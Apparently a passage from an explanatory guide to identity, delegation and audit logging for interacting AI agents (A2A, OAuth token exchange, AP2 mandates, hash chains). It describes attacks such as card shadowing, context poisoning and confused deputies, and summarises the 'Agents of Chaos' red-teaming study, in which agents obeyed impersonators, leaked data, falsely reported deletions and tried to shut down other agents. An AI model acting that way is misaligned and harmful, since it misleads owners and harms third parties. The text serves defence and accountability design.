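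A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. It identifies the travel company only if A knows that the key belongs to that company. The card can include a link to the public key, but an impostor can sign a false card and link to their own key. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare therefore separates checking whether the signature is valid from deciding whether the client wants to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

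Ghumare also reports two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In the first, called shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that requests go to the attacker's agent. Signatures expose this if A accepts only cards signed with the real company's key. In the second, called context poisoning, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the language model that reads them. A signature doesn't help if the signer planted the instructions.

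A genuine card doesn't show that B is honest or competent, or that Ana authorised B to spend €480. If the card says B finds the lowest fare, the signature proves only that the travel company published that claim. The signature also covers only the card. A2A's core message format has no field for a signature, so a saved copy of B's later messages doesn't by itself prove that B sent them.

The A2A specification allows companies to publish unsigned cards and only recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. The Agentic AI Foundation lists signed cards among the features of version 1.0, "for cryptographic identity verification". Signed cards can serve that purpose, but Ana benefits only if the travel company signs B's card and her laptop's vendor has programmed A to check the signature.

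### What the specification requires

The A2A specification uses "must", "should" and "may" in fixed senses. A "must" is binding on anyone who claims to follow the protocol, a "should" is a recommendation that developers can depart from for a good reason, and a "may" is optional. Most of what matters for accountability is only a "should" or is missing.

| | Required | Recommended | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
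| Authentication | Encrypted connections in production; B checks every request against the login rules it has declared | A checks the certificate of B's server and a signature on the card | How A obtains its credentials; what B allows each client to do |
| Tracing | A unique ID for each task | One trace ID that all agents in the chain pass on (companion guidance) | How to link A's task with B to B's task with C |
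| Logging | No credentials or personal data in logs unless necessary and properly protected | Logs of failed logins, refusals and suspicious requests; audit trails for sensitive operations | Format, storage period and access for outsiders |

The authentication rules are the strictest, but they mainly help B decide whether to accept a request. According to A2A's guidance for companies, which predates version 1.0, messages don't carry the identity of the user or the client. That information is in the header, and the login behind it may represent a person, a program or both. If the travel company keeps the messages but discards the login details, it will have an exact record of each request without knowing who made it.

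The same guidance recommends tracing, in which each agent adds a shared ID to its requests so that engineers can follow one job across several systems. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a later version of the text, still recommends this ("should") rather than requires it. Companies that follow the advice may still have gaps in their records, because an agent can receive a task over A2A and then use tools over MCP. Ghumare notes that developers set up monitoring for each layer separately.

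Logs may also be incomplete, because the agent that performs a task decides which messages stay in the task's history, and messages from before the task began may be missing. In Ana's case, B creates the task only after A's first message arrives. B might therefore not keep that message, which contains the €300 limit and is the most important one in the dispute. A should save its own copy, although the travel company would then have to trust a record kept by the other side.

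Developers can add optional extensions to the protocol. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one that returns a log of the tools and agents that an agent called. If B and C both supported it, B's log could include C's, and A would receive an outline of the whole chain, although B would still be reporting on itself. Without extensions, all three agents can do everything the A2A specification requires and still leave Ana unable to connect her request to the charge.

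### MCP and the other protocols

MCP links an agent to tools and data, while A2A links it to other agents that plan their own work. B might use MCP to search a database of seats and A2A to ask C for a payment. B gives a tool defined inputs and receives a structured result, but it describes a task to another agent, which works out how to do it.

The choice of protocol can affect who is at fault. If the payment firm offered a simple "charge card" tool over MCP, B would choose the amount and the tool would charge it. Because C is an agent, it could have asked whether the customer had agreed to €480, and it would be reasonable to question why it didn't. In practice, the distinction between a tool and an agent may be less clear, because a company can put an agent behind something that looks like a tool.

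The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, now looks after both A2A and MCP. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August, and version 1.0 of A2A followed in March 2026. In August 2026, A2A joined MCP, which began at Anthropic, in the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) puts the membership at 247 organisations, with Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo among the newest.

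This arrangement prevents any single vendor from changing the rules to suit itself, which matters when competitors' agents have to work together. But maintaining a protocol does not include supervising the agents that use it. The A2A project provides tools for developers to test whether an agent follows the specification, though an agent could pass every test and still overcharge Ana.

Several other projects fill gaps in A2A and are more supplements than rivals:

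- *AGNTCY*, a framework that Cisco started, works on identities that others can verify and on permissions limited to a single task.
- The *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) handles the authorisation of payments while shopping agents talk over A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Google Cloud and PayPal are using it to extend A2A into commerce. It would be relevant to the step from B to C.
- At the *IETF*, individual engineers have submitted proposals. Rosenberg and Jennings wanted to prepare the ground for official standards, but a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it, and this version expired in April 2026. Such drafts have no official standing.

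### What gets lost or leaked in free text

A2A can deliver a message intact, but an agent rarely forwards it word for word. B's language model reads A's request and writes a new one for C. "Move my trip to Thursday, at most €300 in total" may become "Charge €480 for this booking". Every word of the second message can be accurate, but it omits the limit, so C has no reason to object.

Agents that write to each other in free text can also share too much information. To explain why the trip has to move, A might forward an email that mentions Ana's hospital appointment. The travel company needs the new date but not the reason, and a language model has to judge from context what to leave out. If B includes the email in its request to C, the payment firm gets it too, and Ana has no easy way to find out.

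Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023). They gave models transcripts of meetings in which several people discussed a secret, such as a surprise party, before the person it concerned joined them. Asked to summarise the meeting for everyone present, GPT-4 revealed the secret in about 40% of cases. The figure can't serve as an estimate for A and B, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the test involved one model writing summaries, not agents passing on tasks. But the result does show that a model can leak information without any attacker, just by writing a thorough summary.

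Structured formats reduce both problems, to different degrees:

- *Free text* can express any condition, but each agent has to interpret it. "At most €300" may or may not include taxes.
- *Structured data*, like the second part of A's message, lets ordinary software compare 480 with 300 and stop the payment without consulting a language model. This works only if B's developers know what `maxTotal` means and have written the check.
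- *An extension with a published definition* settles the meaning in advance. It could specify that the limit includes all taxes and fees, and that B has to repeat it in any request to another agent.

Fixed fields also limit leaks of private information, since a form with a date, a booking number and a maximum price has no obvious place to mention a hospital appointment. But most real forms have a comments box, where a language model could still mention it. The A2A specification doesn't require developers to keep structured data strictly separate from text. In its example of structured data, the agent returns a list of support tickets as JSON inside a text part.

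Extensions have a more serious limitation. If A asks for one that B doesn't support, the specification recommends that B ignore it and carry on. B's company can make an extension compulsory for its clients, but A can't require one of B. B could therefore ignore a price limit sent as an extension without returning an error. A's best protection is to read B's card first and refuse to send the request if the extension isn't listed. Ana would then have few travel companies to choose from until many of them supported the extension.

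Structured messages are also easier for people to check. One failure Reid and colleagues examine is communication between agents that drifts beyond what humans can read. If a price limit has its own field, a reviewer can search thousands of records for ones where it is missing. With free text, the reviewer would have to read the conversations or trust another language model to do so.

### Shared files, calendars, chats and memory

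Agents can influence one another without a protocol. If two agents can open the same folder, one can leave a file that the other later treats as an instruction. On Windows, any two agents with access to Ana's Documents folder could do this, even if neither has an Agent Card. A calendar works the same way. Agent A might add "Trip moved to Thursday, budget flexible" as a note for Ana, and another agent might read it the next day and book an expensive hotel.

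When an agent posts a guess in a group chat with five others, each of them may act on it or repeat it. Agents can also use information they saved in memory long before. If A saved "Ana accepts fares up to €500" after an urgent trip, it could apply that limit months later without receiving a new message.

None of these channels comes with a task ID, a declared sender or a state such as "completed". The operating system may record which account changed a file, and the separate agent accounts on Windows make this record more useful. But even a good record shows only who wrote the note. An investigator would still have to find out which agents read it and what they did as a result.

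False statements can spread this way even without an attacker, as a case from AI Village shows. In this public experiment, run by the non-profit organisation Sage, several AI agents work towards a common goal, each with its own computer, and talk in a group chat. An invented list of 93 contacts reportedly ended up as an empty file, and four agents searched for the list over four days. The agents treated the list as real, presumably because others had mentioned it, and the file would have made it more believable.

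A2A would not have detected that the list was invented, because it doesn't check whether messages are true. But if the agents had exchanged the list as an artifact, it would have belonged to a particular task, and any of them could have asked the agent responsible for that task to produce it, instead of relying on one another's claims in a group chat that it existed.

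## How authority passes from a person through a chain of agents

Even if a message from agent A reaches agent B unaltered, B may not be able to tell whether A had the right to send it. B needs to establish which agent it is dealing with, whom that agent acts for, and what it is allowed to do. For example, a valid login to Ana's travel account shows that a request concerns her account, but not whether she or A sent it, or whether she would agree to pay €480.

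### Identifying an agent and its principal

Most proposals build on OAuth, the standard behind the permission screens where a user lets one application read, for example, a calendar stored by another company. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that OAuth systems record delegation inconsistently, and proposes separate fields for the registered application, the person who gave permission, and the agent using that permission.

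The application and the agent need separate fields because many laptops may run the same assistant. The registration identifies the product, but anyone investigating Ana's trip needs to identify the copy that ran on her laptop that afternoon. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, reports that in practice the registration is often the only identification available. MCP's approach made even the registration less informative, since any program could register itself and receive credentials without a link to a real developer or company.

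Better identifiers exist inside companies. SPIFFE, a standard for server software, gives each running program a short-lived, automatically renewed identity document that other programs can verify. This works because a company controls its own servers and can confirm what is running on them. The travel company can't do that for Ana's laptop. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, rates SPIFFE as available today but notes that it covers only identity, not permissions.

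An identifier must also make it possible to find someone who can answer for the agent, and shared credentials can prevent this. If the travel company runs B and four other agents and gives them all the same key for the payment firm's service, C's log would show that the travel company made the request, but not which of its five agents did. A signed Agent Card wouldn't help C, because it identifies the company behind B rather than the running copy of the agent. When A uses Ana's login, the travel company's log records A's actions as Ana's.

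### How a token carries delegation

An *access token* is a short-lived credential that a program presents with its requests. An authorisation server issues it after the user logs in and agrees. The receiving service then checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and what it permits.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. An agent can use the new token to act for Ana in two ways. With *impersonation*, the token names only Ana, so the recipient can't tell the agent from her. With *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both Ana and the agent.

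If all three companies in Ana's case trusted the same authorisation server, delegation would work like this:

1. Ana logs in and authorises A. The server gives A a token that names Ana as the subject and A as the actor.
2. A sends the token to B along with its request.
3. B presents that token to the server, together with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token it can use with C.
4. The server decides whether B may act for Ana. A field in the first token, `may_act`, can name the agents that she has allowed to do so.
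5. The server issues a new token, and B sends it to C.

The decoded token that reaches C might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "exp": 1796480400,
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "charge",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-a"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields name the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. `sub` identifies Ana, the outer `act` identifies B (the current actor), and the inner `act` identifies A (the previous actor). C can read the whole path from Ana to itself in a single credential, which A2A's task IDs don't allow.

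Jones and colleagues require recipients to base their decisions only on the main fields and the current actor, and call earlier actors in the path "informational only". So C could log A's name but couldn't refuse the payment because of A's involvement. C also has to trust the server to have recorded the history correctly. If B had asked for a token in its own name, `sub` would be the travel company, and the record would not include Ana.

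*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme meant to turn this history into evidence. In the stronger versions, each agent signs its own step, and each step builds on the ones before it. One identifier stays with the job from start to finish. A recipient can also sign an acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for a step, which would make it hard for the payment firm to deny having received B's request. An earlier IETF draft (2026) lists MCP and A2A among the systems that lack a standard way to preserve the path.

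Even a perfect chain would not have saved Ana the €180, because every signature on a request to charge €480 could be genuine. Prasad and colleagues note that disclosing the chain doesn't prevent abuse of the message's contents.

### Each agent may do no more than the one before

For that, the permissions themselves have to shrink, or at least not grow, as the task moves along. Let P(X) be the set of actions that X may take with Ana's authority. The rule is then a chain of subsets:

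P(C) ⊆ P(B) ⊆ P(A) ⊆ P(Ana)

Ana may spend whatever her card allows, but she authorizes A to make only charges for Thursday's trip, totaling at most €300. A charge of €480 is outside P(A), so it is also outside P(B) and P(C), which lie within P(A). C can refuse the charge without knowing anything about Ana's travel plans, provided the limit has reached C in a form that C can check.

The rule covers only the authority that comes from Ana. B may also search the travel company's seat database, which Ana can't do, because the company gives it that right. To charge her card, B needs permission from both Ana and the company, so it can make only charges that both allow. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules while agents run, includes such an "authority intersection" to stop agents from gaining power by passing tasks around.

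A limit on each payment doesn't cap total spending. Under a limit of €300 per payment, two charges of €200 are both allowed, and Ana pays €400. The limit has to apply to the sum of all charges, so someone has to keep a running total, even when two agents request payment at the same moment. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves the amount against both the per-payment limit and the total limit before it issues a single-use credential.

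There are two main ways to narrow a token. With token exchange, B asks the authorisation server for a narrower one, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay at each step. RFC 8693 lets the server decide whether to narrow the new token. Newer formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder add a restriction without contacting the issuer. For example, A could add "total at most €300" before passing the token to B. This suits agents that meet on the open web, although these tokens are harder to withdraw early.

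Ana's €300 limit fits poorly into an ordinary OAuth token. The token's `scope` field is a space-separated list of words, such as "email profile", and each service decides what its words mean. A token with the scope "charge" may pass from A to B to C without its scope growing. This formally satisfies the subset rule at every step, but the tokens never included Ana's limit.

### Ana's limit in a signed mandate and in free text

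A user could simply paste a card number into the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, advise against this because the budget then depends on the model's reliability and resistance to attack. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit. Their framework uses three credentials:

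- a *user ID token*, which identifies Ana and is the same kind that people already use to log in to websites;
- an *agent ID token*, which identifies A and can describe its abilities and limitations;
- a *delegation token*, which Ana signs. It refers to the other two and states what A may do and until when.

B can verify all three before it acts. The delegation token can also contain an address where services send records of the agent's actions.

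Google's payments protocol AP2 applies a similar idea to purchases. Its signed documents are called mandates, and with them Ana's rebooking would go differently:

1. A turns her request into an *Intent Mandate*: move the trip to Thursday, total at most €300 including taxes and fees. Ana reads it and signs.
2. B offers a seat for €480.
3. The purchase needs a *Cart Mandate* for that specific offer. A may create one on Ana's behalf only if the offer meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate exactly. Since 480 is more than 300, A has to ask her.
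4. If she declines, C receives no valid Cart Mandate and should refuse to charge the card. If she approves, the record shows that she accepted €480.

AP2 ties a mandate to the contents of the transaction through a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. B therefore can't attach an approval for €290 to a bill for €480. *Provable Authority* also mentions later work by Lan and colleagues, who added single-use enforcement to AP2 to reduce the risk of someone using a mandate twice when several requests run at once.

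If the limit exists only in free text, B's language model can leave it out of the request to C. A's login is still genuine, B's credentials are valid and C has permission to take payments, so none of them has exceeded a permission that a computer could check.

A language model still has to translate Ana's request into a mandate, and South and colleagues warn that users may overlook a subtle mistake when they review the result. If A had written "fare at most €300" without mentioning fees, Ana would have signed a mandate that didn't limit them. South and colleagues suggest a similar check between agents. B would reply with its own structured reading of the permission, for example "one charge, at most €300 including fees", and A or Ana would confirm it before B went ahead.

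B can get around mandates more simply by charging Ana's card without one, if the travel company has the card on file and the payment firm also accepts ordinary charges. Signed limits therefore protect people only once payment firms require them.

### What is in use and what is still a proposal

In a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, South is fairly confident that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one company while the user is present. South says they fall short when agents cross company boundaries, work for hours unattended or pass tasks to other agents. Ana's trip crosses two company boundaries.

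| Work | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Token exchange and nested actors | Approved internet standard |
| Prasad and colleagues | Signed steps along the chain | Individual draft, lapses on 17 December unless renewed |
| McGuinness | Separate fields for application, person and agent | Individual draft; the April version expired on 1 November |
| South and colleagues | Three linked credentials | Research proposal |
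| OpenID Foundation | Guidance, and interfaces for checking permissions | Whitepaper, with standards work in progress |
| AP2 | Signed mandates for purchases | Industry protocol, in use at Google Cloud and PayPal |

AP2 is one of several protocols for purchases by agents. OpenAI and Stripe have one for checkout, and Visa has one that agents use to identify themselves to merchants. Identity providers such as Microsoft and Okta sell their own systems for managing agents, but so far these systems work together only to a limited extent. Reid and colleagues write that the controls they recommend depend on several things that are still missing, including agent identity standards.

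*AI Identity* is more sceptical about one part of the OpenID work, a method that sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent waits. It objects that people can't approve requests as fast as agents produce them. That is true if every action needs approval, but South would reserve such requests for unusual or risky actions, such as a payment €180 over the limit.

### The confused deputy

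Suppose a stranger's agent asks B to rebook a flight and pay with Ana's card. The stranger has no right to use the card, but the travel company lets B charge its customers' cards. If B uses its own credentials to carry out the request, C sees a known agent doing what it is allowed to do.

Security researchers call B a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Checking B's identity more thoroughly won't help, because nobody has stolen a password or forged an identity. Language models are particularly prone to this problem because they receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a sentence in an email can look like an order from the owner.

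The remedy is to check the authority of whoever is behind the request at every privileged step, meaning one that spends money, reads protected data or changes permissions. Ordinary software outside the model has to make this check. South describes two components, one that intercepts each request and one that applies the rules and returns "permit" or "deny". A working group at the OpenID Foundation is developing a common interface between them. For the stranger's request, the software would look for Ana's permission, find none and stop the payment, whatever B's model had concluded.

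The check has to run on every request, not only when the stranger's agent first connects, because the request for Ana's card may arrive ten messages later. Besanson builds on an old computer security idea called the reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof component that mediates all access to a protected resource. It also helps if tokens name their intended recipient and services reject tokens meant for anyone else, as Prasad and colleagues recommend.

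Besanson tested this approach in 50 runs of a simulated purchasing task, comparing it with alternatives such as auditing actions afterwards or filtering the agent's output. With exact rules, the system carried out no action that broke a hard limit. That is close to true by design, since the gate blocks every forbidden action. More usefully, when Besanson made the rules noisy and let some checks fail, violations grew with these errors rather than with the number of chances to break a rule. The simulation can't show how often real companies would write the rules wrongly.

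### OpenClaw and "Agents of Chaos"

Many agents run without such checks. The open-source agent OpenClaw connects a language model of the user's choice to chat services, tools, a memory and a scheduler. Its instructions, personality and long-term memory are text files that it feeds to the model on every turn and can edit itself. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts it every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention. On a personal computer, it can access all local files, credentials and services by default.

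In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the six named agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used the model Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, so the researchers' own computers were not at risk. Each agent's instructions named its owner, but the model had no reliable way to verify who was writing to it.

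The agents carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, even when the person asking wasn't their owner. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another researcher invented a deadline and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it without removing the number, a bank account or medical details.

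A researcher tried to impersonate Ash's owner by changing their Discord display name to the owner's. This failed in the existing channel because Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name. On the false owner's instructions, Ash deleted its memory and settings files, took a new name and reassigned administrator access. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to get Ash to email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person.

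An agent can report that it has finished a task when it has not. A researcher told the agent Ash a secret and asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool to do this, so after two confirmations it reset its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to set up the mail program again. In another case, a researcher complained that Ash had published their name and used this to demand more and more concessions. Ash removed names from its memory files and reported that the record was gone, although the names were still in the current conversation. It also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but kept replying.

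The remaining cases concern other weaknesses, apart from one that went well:

- Two agents that had to answer each other kept going for at least nine days, and simple monitoring requests left background processes running with no end.
- About ten emails with large attachments put a mail server out of action.
- The provider of Kimi K2.5 cut off Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects with an "unknown error".
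- Ash agreed to follow a "constitution" in an online document that a researcher could edit. After the researcher added new rules, Ash tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server. It also shared the document with another agent unprompted.
- Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why the same method failed on Mira's machine.

The study describes five further cases, and in most of them agents resisted improper requests. One agent refused to spread malicious instructions that the researcher had hidden in encoded text or in an image, and it wasn't fooled by fake administrator commands. An agent declined to forge an email's sender address, and Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, though it was technically able to. Doug recognised that a file request Mira had already carried out was suspicious. It warned Mira, and the two agreed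 on a more cautious policy.

In the last case, Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email in which a researcher posed as their owner and claimed that someone had taken over the owner's accounts, but their check was unreliable. They asked the Discord account that the email described as stolen, and an actual thief would have given the same answer.

*Agents of Chaos* doesn't give failure rates, and readers can't calculate them from its sixteen selected cases. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example of each. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the study doesn't document every failed attempt. OpenClaw was also an early product that had frequent faults and needed a lot of human help during setup.

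The measures described above would have prevented some of these failures. A mail system that required the owner's authority for each request would have withheld the 124 emails, and a credential that only the owner could produce would have kept the false display name from working. But a credential can't show that a report is true. The message about the deleted secret really did come from Ash, and someone still had to look in the mailbox to check it, just as Ana has to check her card statement when B reports a task as completed.

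### What identifiers reveal about people

An identifier that lets an investigator trace an agent also lets companies track the person behind it. If A used the same identifier everywhere, the travel company, a pharmacy and a dating site could combine their records into a profile of Ana. South and colleagues consider the login provider a particular risk because it can see which services an agent visits. On Ana's laptop, that provider might well be the platform vendor.

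Several techniques reduce this risk. The provider can give each company a different pseudonym for Ana. With selective disclosure, A could prove that it may spend €300 without revealing her name, though South considers combining this with existing standards and legal requirements a significant challenge. RFC 8693 recommends including as little data as necessary in a token. Prasad and colleagues let companies choose whether a recipient sees the whole chain, part of it or only the current agent. However, a service can't base a decision on earlier agents that are hidden from it.

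Some checks don't involve the person an agent acts for. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, lets the company that runs an agent sign the agent's web requests, so that a website can tell a responsible operator from an anonymous scraper. South worries that this could divide the web, with access for identified agents and restrictions for everyone else. Those restrictions would first affect people who use small or self-built agents.

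For the rebooking, the payment firm needs proof of the €300 limit and a way to reach someone responsible if the charge is wrong. A separate pseudonym for each company would be enough if the issuer could link it to Ana in a dispute. A permanent identifier would make it easier to spot an agent that causes trouble at one company after another. But if the fault is in A's software, thousands of other laptops probably have it too, and companies could track the software version instead of Ana. The issuer would still hold the list that links her pseudonyms, so she would have to trust it to keep the list safe and open it only in a dispute.

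## What agents must record and how the records are protected

If Ana disputes the €480, credentials can help identify the agents involved. To find out what those agents did, an investigator needs an *audit log*, a record of an agent's actions that others can check later. Most software already keeps logs, but engineers design them mainly to find faults in their own systems. The engineers leave out what they already know and delete old entries to save space. An audit log has to be convincing to people outside the company, who may suspect the company of altering it.

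### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach and work backwards. A complete verdict on Ana's payment would cover the action, the circumstances in which the agent took it, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and how far anyone can trust the evidence. Each part depends on a different condition:

- *Action recoverability.* The log covers every action that matters to the rules, in enough detail to reconstruct it. If an entry shows that B called a payment service but omits the amount, the log covers the action without making it recoverable.
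- *Lifecycle coverage.* The log includes retries, refusals, approvals and handoffs. Suppose C's fraud check rejected B's first request and B tried again with a different description. An auditor who sees only the successful charge would take it for an ordinary payment.
- *Policy checkability.* The log contains the facts that a program needs to decide whether the action followed the rule.
- *Responsibility attribution.* An auditor can follow the action back from the agent that carried it out to the person who started the task, here from C to B to A to Ana.
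- *Evidence integrity.* Nobody can change the log without leaving a trace.

Nian and colleagues define measures for each condition, partly because a log can score well on one and badly on another. If B logs all its actions but stores only the names of the tools it used, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is close to zero. A log that covers 90% of a task's phases may lack one step or a thousand, so they also measure the size of the gaps. Each company has to set its own minimum scores, and the researchers give no guidance on what is good enough.

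They also leave open how to interpret a missing entry. If a log contains no approval from Ana, she may never have approved the payment, or the software may not record approvals. Recording the start and end of each phase would help, because readers could then distinguish an approval phase that ended without an answer from one that never took place.

### How one missing field can prevent a verdict

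A useful entry for the handoff from B to C might look like this. No standard defines exactly these fields, but the two drafts discussed below contain similar ones.

```json
{
  "event_id": "b-0417",
  "trace_id": "trip-7f3a",
  "parent_id": "b-0415",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T14:12:07Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "agent-b",
  "delegatee": "agent-c",
  "on_behalf_of": "ana",
  "limit_received": {"maxTotal": 300, "currency": "EUR"},
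  "request_sent": {"operation": "charge", "amount": 480, "currency": "EUR"},
  "approval": "not_requested",
  "recorded_by": "gateway.travel.example",
  "prev_hash": "b26d...",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

A simple program can compare the two amounts. B asked for €480 against a limit of €300 and didn't request approval, so the payment broke Ana's rule. The entry also shows that B received the limit but left it out of its request to C.

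Without the field `limit_received`, an auditor could still see who requested the charge, for how much and for whom, all under a valid signature. But the auditor would have no limit to compare the €480 with. Nian and colleagues allow for this by letting the result of each rule be complied, violated or undecidable (written ⊥).

Let F be the set of fields a rule needs, and let R(s) be the fields that the log preserves about step s. The rule is decidable only if

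F ⊆ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are all the steps that could supply evidence. For Ana's rule, F contains the amount, the currency, the limit and any approval. If no step preserves the limit, F is not a subset of the union, and the result is ⊥.

Nian and colleagues say that this isn't a deep result, but it has a serious practical consequence. The gap comes from the design of the log, so it affects every customer who has set a limit, and more entries of the same design wouldn't close it. If no trace of the missing field survives, no one can add it afterwards. Ana's best hope is that the union includes a step in another company's log, such as A's saved copy of its request, which would make the rule decidable again.

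The condition is a little too strict for rules with exceptions. If the log showed that Ana had approved €480, an auditor could clear B without knowing her original limit. A company designing a log would therefore do better to list every combination of facts that would show whether each rule was followed.

The method also works only for rules that a program can check, such as "at most €300". It doesn't cover rules that depend on context, such as "don't reveal anything that could identify the customer", which Nian and colleagues leave for future research.

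### One trace identifier for three companies

The field `trace_id` connects B's entry with the other two logs. A creates the identifier when Ana makes her request and sends it to B in the header of the web request. B copies it into its own log and into its request to C, which does the same. Each entry also names its *parent*, the earlier event that led to it. An investigator with access to all three logs could search for `trip-7f3a` and put the entries together:

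| Log | Event | Parent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a-0092 | none | Ana asks to move her trip, for at most €300 |
| A | a-0093 | a-0092 | A sends the request and the limit to B |
| B | b-0415 | a-0093 | B receives both |
| B | b-0417 | b-0415 | B asks C to charge €480 and sends no limit |
| C | c-8810 | b-0417 | C charges the card |

The parent links preserve the order of events even if the companies' clocks disagree. The links break if B starts a new trace for its payment request, perhaps because the payment firm's older software discards identifiers it doesn't recognise. A trace identifier doesn't give Ana the right to see what B and C recorded.

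Software companies already trace requests in this way to find slow or faulty services. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for collecting such traces, has conventions for AI agents that include common names for events such as starting an agent or running a tool. In 2025 these conventions were still under development, and storing message contents was optional. A trace could therefore follow the conventions but omit Ana's limit, which was in a message.

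Engineers may also keep only a sample of their traces. Google's Dapper, from which this kind of tracing descends, kept one in 1,024. That is enough to find a slow service, because the problem will recur in a later sample. But Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* points out that the same rate would lose 99.9% of the evidence about who authorised a sensitive action. Kovrr is a vendor with an interest in finding gaps, but its arithmetic is right. To prevent this loss, a company can record every payment and delegation, and sample the rest.

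### Two drafts for a common format

Two proposals at the IETF would give companies a shared way to keep such records. Both are individual drafts without official standing.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe how the parties' records fit together. Their version of May 2026 expired on 19 November. It proposes four types of record:

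- *Interaction records* cover what the user asked for, approved or refused, as well as conversations between agents.
- *Action records* cover what happened at the point where an action took effect.
- *Delegation records* cover who passed which authority to whom, and under what constraints.
- *Authorisation transition records* cover changes in permission, so that an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any given moment.

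All four types share a trace identifier. Every party records its own behaviour, and a service logs each request as it arrived instead of relying on the agent's account of it. An auditor can then compare the logs. If B's log showed the €300 limit in its request to C, but C's log showed the request without it, the two companies would have to explain the difference. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

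*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out a more detailed format for individual entries, with twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identifier and software version, the type of action, the outcome and a hash of the previous entry. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and lapses on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

Another mandatory field records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written after a payment can show that the payment happened, but it can't prove that anyone checked the limit first. Sharif therefore requires software to log a refusal, or a decision to ask a person, before anything else happens. The format requires one entry before and one after each payment by a system that the EU classes as high-risk.

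The format stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. If B's entry includes a hash of its input, an auditor can hash the request that A saved and compare the two. A match would show that B had recorded exactly that text. The hash is of little use if nobody kept the text, because the text can't be recovered from it.

Sharif's record of a delegation must include the receiving agent's identity, the level to which that identity has been verified, and a hash of the task, but the task's constraints are optional. B could therefore follow the format and still omit the €300 limit, leaving an auditor with the undecidable case described above. The mandatory fields also lack a trace identifier that spans several companies, so the two drafts would work better together than alone.

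### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An ordinary log is a file or a database, and anyone with the right access can change a line. A *hash chain* makes such a change detectable by including the previous hash in the calculation of each new one. If rᵢ is record number i and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

with a fixed starting value h₀. Writing out the third hash shows what it depends on:

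h₃ = H(H(H(h₀, r₁), r₂), r₃)

If someone replaces record r₂ with an altered version, r₂′, the new hash h₂′ = H(h₁, r₂′) will differ from h₂, because nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The third hash is calculated from the second, so it changes too, and so does every later one.

Here is what happens to B's log if someone at the travel company deletes Ana's limit from the second record. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones, which have 64 characters.

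| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B opens a task for Ana's booking | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. A's request, "at most €300" (edited to remove the limit) | 81c4 | d07e |
| 3. B reserves the afternoon flight | b26d | 4a93 |
| 4. B asks C to charge €480 | e510 | 96cf |

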